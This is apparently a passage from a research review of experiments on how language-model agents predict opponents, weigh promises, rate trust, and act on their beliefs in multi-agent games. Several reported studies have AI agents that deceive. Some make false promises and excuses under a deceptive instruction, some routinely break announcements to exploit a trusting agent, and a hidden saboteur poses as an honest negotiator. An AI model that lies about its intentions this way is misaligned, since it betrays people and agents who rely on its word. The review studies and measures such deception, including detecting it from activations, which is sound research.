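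To explain the wins, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score, to search for short programs that predicted a player's next move. The programs that best described people and gpt-oss 120B kept a running tally of how often the opponent had played each move. Those for the Gemini models kept separate tallies depending on the previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 used an even larger table of tallies. This suggests that the stronger models tracked which moves tended to follow which, while people relied more on overall frequencies. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the players' behaviour, and don't claim that the models carry out the same calculations internally.

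These successes are compatible with the failures in the other experiments. A player that finds a rule that holds 90% of the time can keep winning without updating again, so shrinking updates would not hurt its results. It also needs to predict only the opponent's most likely next move, and nobody asked the models how probable that move was. The games therefore show that by late 2025 the best models could find a stable pattern faster than people, but they do not test calibration.

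The models were much less successful when the opponent also looked for patterns in their play. None of the best-fitting programs allowed for an opponent that modelled the player. Against the two hardest pattern-seeking opponents, people and gpt-oss 120B won less often than random play would have, which means the opponents were exploiting them. The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 did only slightly better than random play.

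## Promises and trust: revising beliefs when commitments are kept or broken

When an agent announces its next move, the others can use the announcement to predict what it will do. Once they have seen the move, they can compare it with the announcement and revise their view of how reliable that agent is.

### What a promise is worth as evidence

Announcements in most of these experiments are cheap talk, so an unreliable agent can make the same promise as a reliable one at no cost. A promise to cooperate should therefore change a listener's odds only as much as this ratio allows:

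odds after the promise = odds before × P(promise | speaker will cooperate) / P(promise | speaker will defect)

In the prisoner's dilemma, the ratio may be close to 1. A player who means to defect earns 5 if its partner cooperates and 1 if not, so it also has reason to promise cooperation. In the Weakest Link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. A player who plans to make no effort earns 0 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by promising otherwise, and promises deserve more belief than in the prisoner's dilemma.

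*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) measured how much promises revealed in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Every player was Gemma 3 12B with a hidden instruction to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. After choosing a move, each player wrote one sentence, which its partner read before the next round. One bit of information is enough to settle a choice between two moves. Messages from neutral and benevolent players carried about half a bit about the sender's next move, compared with 0.02 bits for deceptive players.

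The deceptive players promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and in 75% of those in which they cooperated. A promise was therefore 0.84 times as likely in a cooperative round as in a defecting one, so a promise from a partner known to be deceptive should lower a 50% chance of cooperation to 46%. A classifier trained on the wording of the players' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling which promises they meant to keep, while one trained on the model's activations separated the cases perfectly. However, those activations were recorded as the model was stating its move, so the second classifier may have detected only the word the model was about to write.

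An agent that meets an unfamiliar model also needs a starting estimate of how often such models keep their word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games played only once. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios.

That figure is a poor starting estimate for most purposes. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six, so a model that ignored its announcement and acted at random would break it half the time in the first group and five times out of six in the second. If the games count equally, that averages 67%, not far above the observed rate. Most of the models' reasoning also did not mention breaking a promise, which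 suggests that many of them gave the announcement little weight.

### The same model in six games

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the agents write their own announcements and play the same six games for ten rounds. Five agents took part in each run. In each round, the agents planned privately, announced their actions one at a time after seeing any earlier announcements, and then acted. After each round, every agent saw all the announcements, actions and payoffs, and rated each of the others from 1 to 5 with a short comment. It then used the ratings and comments in its next private plan.

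The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | What makes it difficult | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | The group splits the bill, which rewards ordering the expensive dish | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol Bar | Going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
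| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the group catches too many fish | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Somebody must make a sacrifice | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public Goods | Everyone shares a pool, including those who pay nothing in | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

The widest range for any one model is Llama's, from 10.1% to 98.6%, which is too wide for a single rate to describe how honest Llama is. Shi and colleagues report a range of 0% to 98.6% for the same model, but that combines Claude's lowest rate with Llama's highest.

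Suppose an observer knows only that Llama breaks 64% of its announcements across the six games, and so always predicts a 64% chance that it will break the next one. If the games come up equally often, the observer is perfectly calibrated overall, with a Brier score of 0.23. Using a separate rate for each game would lower the score to 0.11. Predicting a model's behavior in one game from its record in another can be much worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. An observer who watched Llama keep 90% of its announcements in the fishing game and expected the same in the bar game would score 0.80.

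A broken announcement can also leave everybody better off. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish but nearly always ordered the cheap one, which benefited the whole table. Because the menu has only two dishes, a listener who expects the opposite of what the agents announce can predict their orders as well as if they almost always kept their word.

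### What a trust rating measures

The 1–5 ratings show whether agents revise their trust in the right direction. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Public Goods game is the clearest case, because its agents went against every announcement they made in the first round and few after that. The last column of the table gives the average rating, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100%.

| Round | Announcements kept in that round | Kept since the start | Average trust rating | Rating, rescaled |
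|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% | 1.98 | 25% |
| 3 | 82% | 55% | 2.58 | 40% |
| 5 | 94% | 69% | 3.50 | 63% |
| 7 | 94% | 76% | 3.87 | 72% |
| 10 | 92% | 80% | 4.19 | 80% |

Read this way, trust lags behind the record at first and catches up by the end. That looks roughly proportionate for an agent that weights every round equally. But the first round was clearly unlike the rest, and an agent that recognized the change would expect its partners to keep more than 90% of their announcements by the end. Compared with that expectation, the same ratings would count as mild anchoring. The ratings show no sign of flip-flopping, though averaging over many agents could hide it.

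The rescaling is an assumption, and the ratings cannot settle which verdict is right. The prompt defines 4 as "probably trustworthy", which one agent might use for 70% and another for 90%. It also defines 1 as "will definitely defect/lie", although defecting and lying are different things. The Diner's Dilemma pulls them apart:

| Who rates whom | What everyone usually ordered | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
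| Llama agents rate one another | Cheap (cooperation) | 1.07 |
| GPT agents rate one another | Expensive (defection) | 1.17 |
| Four Claude agents rate one GPT agent, last five rounds | Expensive (defection) | 4.06 |

Ratings were low in the first group, where agents almost always cooperated, and in the second, where they always defected. In the third, ratings were high although agents defected, because they had learned to announce the expensive dish truthfully. The ratings evidently depend more on whether agents' words match their actions than on whether they cooperate. They are also inconsistent as a measure of honesty. Claude's agents rated one another 3.73 when they had kept 73% of their announcements in Public Goods, but 2.92 with the same record at the end of the Diner's Dilemma.

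Calibration doesn't apply to a rating with no stated probability, which can only rank partners well or badly. Asking instead for the probability that a partner's next action will match its announcement would be no harder, and researchers could compute a Brier score from the answers.

### When groups mix models

Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four agents of another model in the Diner's Dilemma. When Llama announced first, it earned an average of 0.82 per round in the GPT group, where each GPT agent earned 2.37, and 0.02 in the Claude group, where each Claude agent earned 2.62. These large gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everybody else.

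Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. On this account, when the others promise to order cheap dishes, Llama believes them, orders cheaply too, and ends up helping to pay for the expensive dishes they actually order.

Other figures in the paper indicate that false promises can explain only part of Llama's losses. The Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements when Llama announced first, and 26% when it announced last. The payoffs are what one would expect if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in about half the rounds. So the Claude agents must mostly have said truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. Llama's order matched the others' announcements 52% of the time among GPT agents and 55% among Claude agents, which is close to chance.

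Llama's trust in the Claude agents rose from 2.08 in the first five rounds to 3.27 in the last five, which was sensible because their announcements were mostly true. Its mistake was ordering the cheap dish. In any single round, the expensive dish leaves a diner $3.80 better off whatever the others order, because it adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the diner's share of the bill. Trusting the others therefore can't justify ordering the cheap dish. Only a hope of influencing later rounds could, and a persistent gap is poor support for that hope.

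The pattern also depends on the mix of models. In a group of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT agents. Shi and colleagues advise testing the actual combination of models before deploying it, which is safer than relying on any general rule about which model exploits which.

### Trust that carries over between negotiations

In the Diner's Dilemma an agent meets the same situation every round. Real counterparts come back with new business, and an agent has to decide what to infer about them from an old dispute. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, built a test of this called TASMAN. Five parties negotiate 20 different projects one after another, each with five issues to settle. A deal needs four of the five votes, and the parties have up to 15 rounds to reach one. One party secretly wants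 every negotiation to fail but has to look like an ordinary tough bargainer. Between negotiations, the agents keep no transcripts, only a trust score for each counterpart, which starts at 0.5.

The researchers compared three ways of updating that score. The first is the *beta reputation system*, a method from 2002. After each negotiation, the model counts good and bad observations of a counterpart, such as keeping a commitment or rejecting a deal it had earlier endorsed. Ordinary code then computes

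good evidence = 0.9 × old good evidence + share of the new observations that were good

bad evidence = 0.9 × old bad evidence + share of the new observations that were bad

trust = (good evidence + 1) / (good evidence + bad evidence + 2)

The 1 and the 2 put trust at 0.5 before any evidence, and the 0.9 makes old evidence fade. In these examples, all the observations in a negotiation are either good or bad:

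| Record | Good evidence | Bad evidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Five good negotiations | 4.10 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Five good, then one bad | 3.69 | 1 | 0.70 |
| One bad, then five good | 4.10 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Without fading, the last two rows would both be 0.75, so the formula builds in the assumption that counterparts can change. It also gives each negotiation the same weight, whether the model reported one observation or a dozen. Trust stays between 0.08 and 0.92 however long the record. These limits keep an agent from becoming certain, but they would leave it underconfident about a partner who was reliable every time.

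In the *rubric* method, the model itself scores each counterpart on five measures, including how often the counterpart's rejection was decisive and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. In the *free-form* method, the model chooses its own criteria. In both methods, the model then computes the new trust score as 70% of the old score plus 30% of the latest assessment.

All three methods found the saboteur quickly. In the main setting, by the fifth negotiation, honest agents ranked it as their least trusted counterpart in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, when picking one of four at random would give 25%. These are the rates over all 20 negotiations for the two models that Sarker and colleagues studied most closely:

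| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | Trust in the saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 89.5–95.4% (both models) | 89.5–95.4% (both models) | 0.42–0.51 |
| Rubric | 74.0–76.9% | 95.5–97.4% | 0.39–0.48 |
| Free-form | 97.8–98.1% | 75.1–89.2% | 0.19–0.20 for Gemini, 0.62 for Grok without guidance |

The beta scores rank the parties well, but they are not probabilities that a party is the saboteur. An agent that had identified the saboteur would put that probability near 1 for the saboteur and near 0 for every other party, whereas the saboteur's beta score stays about where it started. The agents reported few bad observations of the saboteur, so the method separated the parties mainly by raising trust in the honest ones. A beta score can be read as a different probability, the expected share of good observations next time. Sarker and colleagues could test its calibration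 against the next negotiation, but they report only rankings and gaps.

This experiment also can't reveal much about how agents revise beliefs, because the saboteur never reforms and the honest parties never become dishonest. One warning sign is that agents using the free-form method changed the weights of their criteria between consecutive negotiations in at least 98% of cases, moving about 30% of the weight each time. A counterpart's score could therefore swing because the agent had reweighted its criteria, which would be flip-flopping even if each assessment sounded reasonable. Keeping 70% of the old score dampens such swings.

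Knowing who the saboteur was did not by itself lead to more deals. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in agreement. Where several figures appear, they are for the three methods.

| Honest parties | Model | No trust scores | Trust scores only | Scores and advice on using them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard bargainers, two flexible | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0 | 47.0–53.0 | 45.0–50.5 |
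| Two hard bargainers, two flexible | Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.5 | 41.0–46.5 | 50.5–53.5 |
| One hard bargainer, three flexible | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 43.0–48.5 | 42.5–52.5 |
| One hard bargainer, three flexible | Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.5 | 35.5–45.0 | 58.0–68.5 |

Scores alone never raised agreement by a statistically significant amount. With advice, Grok's agreement rose by 9 to 23 points. The advice depended on informative scores, since agents that got the same advice with every score fixed at 0.5 mostly did slightly worse than agents with no scores.

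Grok's gains did not come from more accurate trust. In the setting with one hard bargainer, agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points when Grok agents with advice were given the trust scores Grok had formed without it. Four votes are enough for a deal, so the saboteur can block one only if an honest party also rejects it. In the main setting, about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores included a proposal that was good enough for every honest party but failed because one of them joined the saboteur in rejecting it. That honest party usually ranked the saboteur lowest, but it recognized that its own vote was decisive in only 0.8% of cases.

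### Paying to check a teammate

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by what agents spend to avoid relying on one another, rather than by trust scores, which agents can report without giving anything up. In its game, four agents each solve one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when one of them submits all four answers correctly. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check a teammate's puzzle. Submitting a wrong answer kills the agent that submits it, and if nobody submits anything in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents run on the model under test, while a script controls the fourth, including when it gets a wrong answer.

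Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game on all teammates, excluding games in which the scripted agent was wrong.

| Model | No memory | Scripted agent always right | Scripted agent wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
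| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four larger models learned to check a reliable team much less, by 58% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, which is anchoring in its plainest form: a long clean record made almost no difference. (Chen's paper contradicts itself on whether the smaller drop for GPT-5.4 mini is significant.)

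Chen writes that after a partner made one early error, the models kept checking that partner much more than a flawless one. This holds for most of the models, but Sonnet checked both almost equally. The runs with a flawless partner also continued until behaviour settled, while the others stopped after 11 games, so the averages cover different stretches of play.

Trust took longer to recover after an error than to form in the first place, and Chen likens this to the human tendency to weigh bad impressions more than good ones. But a Bayesian would recover slowly too. Suppose an agent with four coins is ready to submit and doubts only one answer. Checking costs one coin, and skipping the check risks all four, so checking pays if the answer has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that the agent begins with no idea how reliable its teammate is, treating every error rate as equally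 likely. After *f* errors and *k* correct answers, the chance of another error is

(f + 1) / (f + k + 2)

With no errors, this estimate falls to 25% after two correct answers. Each error adds three to the number needed, so it takes five correct answers with one error and eight with two. An agent that keeps checking for most of an 11-game run after two errors may therefore be revising its belief exactly as much as the evidence warrants.

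The models differed in where they directed the extra checks. After one early error, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the scripted agent, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. The two Claude models spread theirs over the whole team. Chen compares this to collective punishment, but some of it is reasonable because the game never announces who made an error. When an agent dies after submitting a wrong password, its teammates learn only that at least one of the four answers was wrong.

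Chen's most interesting result is that models checked a scripted agent more when its two errors came close together at the start. When the agent was wrong in games 1 and 2, Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at it, compared with 24% when the agent was wrong in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. If the agent's error rate is fixed, timing should make no difference, and if it can change, the error in game 5 should matter more because it is more recent. But the averages are not quite comparable, because those for errors in games 1 and 5 include games 2 to 4, when the agent had made only one error.

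A fairer comparison uses games 9 to 11, in runs where the scripted agent made errors in games 1 and 2 and runs where it made them in games 4 and 5. At the start of game 9, the agent has made two errors and given six correct answers in both sets of runs. The figures are the share of checks aimed at the scripted agent.

| Model | Errors in games 1 and 2 | Errors in games 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 39% |
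| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 43% |

Opus gave more weight to the older errors, which looks like anchoring on a first impression. GPT-5.1 and Gemini gave more weight to the recent ones, as they should if they thought the other agent's reliability might change. With only ten runs in each condition, these results are only tentative evidence. Checks also depend on how much a model dislikes risk, so they can show that its trust changed but not what probability it now assigns.

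### When a defection may be an accident

An agent that breaks a promise may have meant to keep it. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' games, the software reversed each intended move with 10% probability. The players knew unintended moves could happen, but not how often.

Accidents change what a single defection means. Suppose one partner in five is an exploiter who always intends to defect, and the others always intend to cooperate. Without accidents, one defection would prove that the partner is an exploiter. With them, an exploiter defects 90% of the time and an honest partner 10%, so

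P(exploiter | one defection) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

If the partner then cooperates, the probability falls back to 0.20, because an honest partner is nine times as likely to cooperate as a dishonest one. Two defections in a row would raise it to 0.95. Moving from 0.20 to 0.69 and back is the correct update here. GPT-4 never forgave a defection in the 2023 experiments, and an agent that behaves this way would eventually stop cooperating with every honest partner.

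After both players had defected, neutral Gemma players who could not send messages returned to cooperation only 9% of the time. In one game, both concluded by round 20 that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. With messages, the rate rose to 22%. This increase is reasonable because the messages did predict the sender's next move, but the experiment recorded no stated beliefs. A player may also have kept defecting to avoid being the first to risk cooperating, even if it thought its partner was quite likely honest.

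Messages also let deceptive players call a deliberate defection an accident, an excuse that is cheap talk. If honest and deceptive players offer it equally often, a listener should ignore it and wait for the next few moves, when an exploiter can appear cooperative only by cooperating.

In a four-player game about a shared orchard, deceptive players' excuses seemed to work. Each round, a player either harvests apples or cleans up waste, and too much waste ruins the crop. A lone deceptive player among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round when players could send messages and 3.76 when they couldn't. Deceptive players had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. When the group included a deceptive player, the others cleaned in 71% to 78% of rounds with messages, compared with 62% to 63% without.

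This could mean that they believed the pledges, but they cleaned more often than that belief would require. The orchard needs two cleaners per round, so players who expected all four to share the work would each clean half the time, and three players who expected no help from the fourth would each clean two-thirds of the time. The players who heard the pledges cleaned more than two-thirds of the time. They may have disbelieved the deceiver and cleaned anyway, because the rules gave them no way to keep it away from the apples.

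## From belief to action: whether agents act on what they believe, and how reliable confidence is when they act

An agent can lose because it acts against its beliefs or because it acts on a confident belief that is wrong. Both failures can produce the same move, but they need different fixes, since a more accurate belief doesn't help an agent that ignores it.

Take again the partner who kept two promises and broke a third, and who is an exploiter with probability 0.409. (Exploiters keep half their promises and reliable partners keep 95%.) Suppose the agent can now rely on a fourth promise. It gains 2 points if the partner keeps the promise, loses 3 if not, and gets nothing if it declines. The chance that the partner keeps the promise is

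0.409 × 0.5 + 0.591 × 0.95 ≈ 0.766

so relying is worth 2 × 0.766 − 3 × 0.234 ≈ 0.83 points on average. The *belief-action gap* is the expected payoff of the best choice minus that of the agent's actual choice, with both calculated from the agent's own belief.

| Belief that the partner is an exploiter | Best choice given that belief | Actual choice | Belief-action gap | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
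| 0.409 (correct) | Rely | Decline | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 (too suspicious) | Decline | Decline | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 (too suspicious) | Decline | Rely | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.1 (too trusting) | Rely | Rely | 0 | 0 |

An agent that declines to rely loses 0.83 points whether it ignored a correct belief or followed a wrong one. An agent that is too suspicious but relies anyway makes two errors that cancel out.

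### Information that models don't use

Sobotka and colleagues looked for a gap between belief and action in 1,000 matrix games with random payoffs. For Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, they computed the best response to each model's decoded belief about how often the opponent played each move, meaning the move with the highest expected payoff. The best response would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

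That 95% mostly measures how often the decoded belief pointed to the better move, and it could be just as high for a model that played almost perfectly. The researchers scored each model on the probabilities it gave to both moves, so a model that gives the better move a 99% probability still scores slightly lower than a player who always chooses it. With only two moves, the best response to the decoded belief scores higher than such a model whenever that response is the better move, and lower otherwise.

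The size of the shortfall is better evidence. Llama closed only 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, the same as a player who chose the better move about 67% of the time. Best responses to its decoded beliefs would have closed more than 97%. The models also fell short when the researchers counted only each model's most likely move, and when the researchers used stated beliefs instead of decoded ones.

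It is less clear that Llama acted against its own belief. The hidden fact in these games is a frequency, which even a simple classifier can estimate from the record of play. The payoff comparison may therefore show only that counting the opponent's moves and doing a short calculation beats the model. The result for stated beliefs is stronger evidence, because the model produced those numbers itself.

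Some of the shortfall came from a preference for one move's label and had nothing to do with the opponent. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was move A, but when it was move B, the probability was lower and varied widely. When the researchers swapped the labels, Llama still favoured the letter A, not the option listed first. GPT-5.4 mini tended to favour B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, showed little preference for either letter.

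Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the decoded belief influences the model's move. They added a multiple of the classifier's weights to the model's activations, which pushes the decoded belief towards a different opponent strategy without changing the prompt. They checked whether the model's play moved closer to how it plays when the opponent has that strategy. In the matrix games it did so in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the rate was about 50%.

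The decoded belief has a weak effect on moves, perhaps because the model makes little use of its belief or because the classifier found only part of what the model uses. Sobotka and colleagues reply that both count as a belief-action gap, because the model failed to use accurate information that was available in an easily readable form. That follows from their definition, but showing that a model left information unused is a weaker result than showing that it believed one thing and did another.

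Writing the decoded belief into the prompt strongly affected the models' moves and reduced the preference for A. However, it did not consistently raise payoffs, even though the decoded belief was good.

The gap is smaller in a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. A best response to its stated belief would have scored higher in 8.5% of games with two moves and 28.1% of games with three. These figures aren't comparable with the 95%. They can be this low only because GPT-5.4 mini usually put nearly all its probability on one move and so tied with the best response. The rise from two moves to three suggests that the simplest games make the model look better than it is.

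### Whether reasoning first closes the gap

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The whole map was visible and there was no other agent, so the experiment doesn't test how well models read intentions, but it isolates the step from belief to action.

Averaged over 3,194 decisions, the gap between the model's beliefs and its actions was 0.467 when it had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. But the decoded belief about its own situation became less precise after reasoning. The classifier identified the exact location in 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

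The gap depends on how much the agent values each outcome, and the researchers had to infer those values from the model's own moves. The inferred values correctly predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The gap may therefore have fallen partly because the inferred values fitted the later moves better.

Okcu and colleagues also describe three moves in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately. These are the plainest examples of acting against a stated belief, but three chosen examples can't show how often it happens.

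### Beliefs and actions in card and dice games

Kingston and colleagues scored both the model's belief and its action at every decision in five games. The games were two simple forms of poker, Liar's Dice, the bidding game Goofspiel, and Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's pieces. The models were Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B, all small by 2026 standards.

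The reference for beliefs was the *equilibrium posterior*, the probability that Bayes' rule gives to each hidden card if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. Kuhn poker, the simplest of the five games, shows how this works. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king, and each player puts in one chip and receives one card. An agent with the queen starts with a 50% probability that its opponent has the king. In equilibrium, an opponent who moves first bets three times as often with a king as with a jack, so after a bet

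P(king | bet) = (0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75

The agent can fold and lose its chip, or call by adding a second one. Calling wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king. If the probability of a king is 75%, the expected payoff of calling is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1, the same as folding. The agent should therefore call if it puts that probability below 75% and fold if it puts it above. Kingston and colleagues can use this threshold to check whether an action fits the agent's stated belief, even if the belief is wrong.

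The stated beliefs were on average 0.250 to 0.288 away from the equilibrium posterior in total variation distance. In the example, an agent that ignored the bet and stayed at 50% would be 0.25 away. The averages include each player's first decision of a hand, which is easier because the opponent has revealed little or nothing. At later decisions the distance was 0.42 to 0.43, about the same as for an agent that never updated (0.42 to 0.49), so the models' beliefs gained almost no accuracy from their opponents' moves.

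The next table shows how often the actions fitted the stated beliefs. The last column covers only combinations of game and opponent where the model's moves mostly varied with the situation.

| Model | Probability given to a best response | Chance level | Margin over chance where moves varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.528 | 0.376 | 0.19 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.431 | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.390 | 0.361 | −0.04 |

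The last column matters because a model that always makes the same move can match its stated belief only by accident. At temperature 0, OLMo made the same move in Kuhn poker whatever card it held. It stopped doing this at temperature 0.2, so the behavior was partly due to the temperature setting, but the overall agreement between beliefs and actions hardly changed.

OLMo's actions had no detectable connection with its stated beliefs, while Qwen's had a modest one. Qwen's connection was strongest in Liar's Dice, where 44% of its bids fit its stated belief, compared with 14% expected from random bidding.

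The model's two answers may conflict because the prompts differed, not because it ignored its belief. The answers came from separate queries, and only the belief prompt described the opponent as impossible to exploit. In the Kuhn example, a model given that description might reasonably put the chance that the opponent holds the king at 80%, which implies folding. Without the description, the same model might assume that the opponent bluffs often, and call. Both answers would be sensible under their own assumptions but would still be scored as inconsistent. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

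The models' actions fitted the equilibrium posterior about as well as they fitted the models' stated beliefs. Qwen's margin over chance was 0.19 against the posterior and 0.18 against its stated beliefs, and the other two models' margins were also close. If the models had been acting on more accurate beliefs than they stated, their actions should have fitted the posterior clearly better, so this is some evidence against such hidden beliefs. However, the posterior is itself the wrong standard for opponents that don't play an equilibrium.

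Such mismatches also occur outside these games. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that models' stated confidence often conflicted with their behaviour in interactive tasks, such as betting on prediction markets. They too asked for the confidence in a separate setting, so the same objection applies.

### Confidence at the moment of capture

Joshi's model gives its belief and its move in one reply, which avoids the problem of separate calls. In his game, Regent Chess, a player wins immediately by capturing the opponent's royal piece, the Regent. A player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece without using a turn, and can do so again after 15 more moves. Because the other player can choose to change this hidden fact during the game, it resembles a changing intention more closely than a role or a dealt card does.

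Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played 80 games against a chess program. Joshi looked at the captures where the model had given at least a 50% probability that the piece it was taking was the Regent. A calibrated model would be right in at least half of them. Flash-Lite was right in 1 of 62 (0 of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second). Taking a piece that is probably the Regent is an excellent move, so these captures fitted the model's stated beliefs, even though those beliefs were wrong.

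The model's Brier score was 0.1445 over all captures in the first batch, including low-confidence ones. A uniform guess over the opponent's remaining pieces scored 0.0203, about one-seventh of the model's score (lower is better), and the ratio was almost the same in the second batch.

Captures are a selected sample, though. Joshi points out that a piece the model can capture is less likely than average to be the Regent. Capturing the Regent also ends the game, so a game can contain many wrong captures but only one right one. These facts explain why correct captures were rare, but they don't justify the model's confidence, because it could see which pieces were exposed. Over many games, the probabilities a calibrated agent assigns to its captures should still add up to the number that were correct.

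Because of the selection, 1 in 62 is not the accuracy of the model's confident statements in general. When Joshi scored every usable answer after the opening moves, with or without a capture, Flash-Lite still did worse than the uniform guess, by 0.059 in one batch and 0.070 in the other, but this deficit was smaller than the one at captures.

Flash-Lite was also a poor model to generalize from. Joshi notes that another benchmark, ConfidenceBench, had ranked it the worst calibrated of 15 models by a wide margin. He argues that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, whereas 99.3% of Flash-Lite's deficit at captures in the first batch came from captures where it was highly confident. But the Brier score squares errors, so a wrong answer given 90% confidence scores 0.81, while one given 10% scores 0.01. When almost every captured piece is ordinary, a few confident errors will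 make up most of the total for any overconfident model. The result may reflect a general habit of giving extreme numbers as much as any difficulty with hidden information.

Joshi's results for other models, published in August 2026, rest on few captures.

| Model | Correct high-confidence captures | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
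| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output limit | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with the shorter limit were probably overconfident too, since their intervals lie below 50%, though Gemini 3 Flash's only just does. Eight captures are too few to tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was well calibrated or badly overconfident.

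A more basic limitation is that the opponent, Joshi's chess program, follows fixed rules that don't depend on what the model believes. Given that royal status had moved, a predictor's top three guesses included the new Regent 83.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a simple baseline. But the program timed the transfers almost at random, so for most of the game the correct prediction was a low probability for each of many pieces.

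Flash-Lite's error was therefore to be confident about something it had almost no information about. This fits a wider pattern reported in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of ordinary tests in which models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Flash-Lite's error doesn't show whether a model can follow an opponent whose secret moves serve a plan, because this opponent had no plan.

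Asking for the belief and the move in one reply may also have added to the overconfidence, since a model that had already chosen a capture might name that square as the Regent's to justify the move. Asking for the belief first, on a copy of the conversation, would test this.

Joshi also reports a gap between belief and action. In 91 captures, the model had named at least two possible squares for the Regent, and in 67 of these (73.6%) it captured on a square it had not named. This is weak evidence that the model acted against its beliefs, because taking an undefended queen is usually a good move whether or not the queen is royal, and Joshi did not work out which move would have been best given the model's belief.

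### What a win, a probability and an action can reveal

A single win is almost no evidence of what an agent believes, and a long run of wins shows only that its moves work against those opponents. Other signs of competent play are no better as evidence. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek V4 Flash made only legal moves in Regent Chess, at about a twenty-eighth of the cost per game, but it gave a usable belief on just 3.8% of turns. The missing answers are not wrong beliefs, but they could not be detected from the quality of play.

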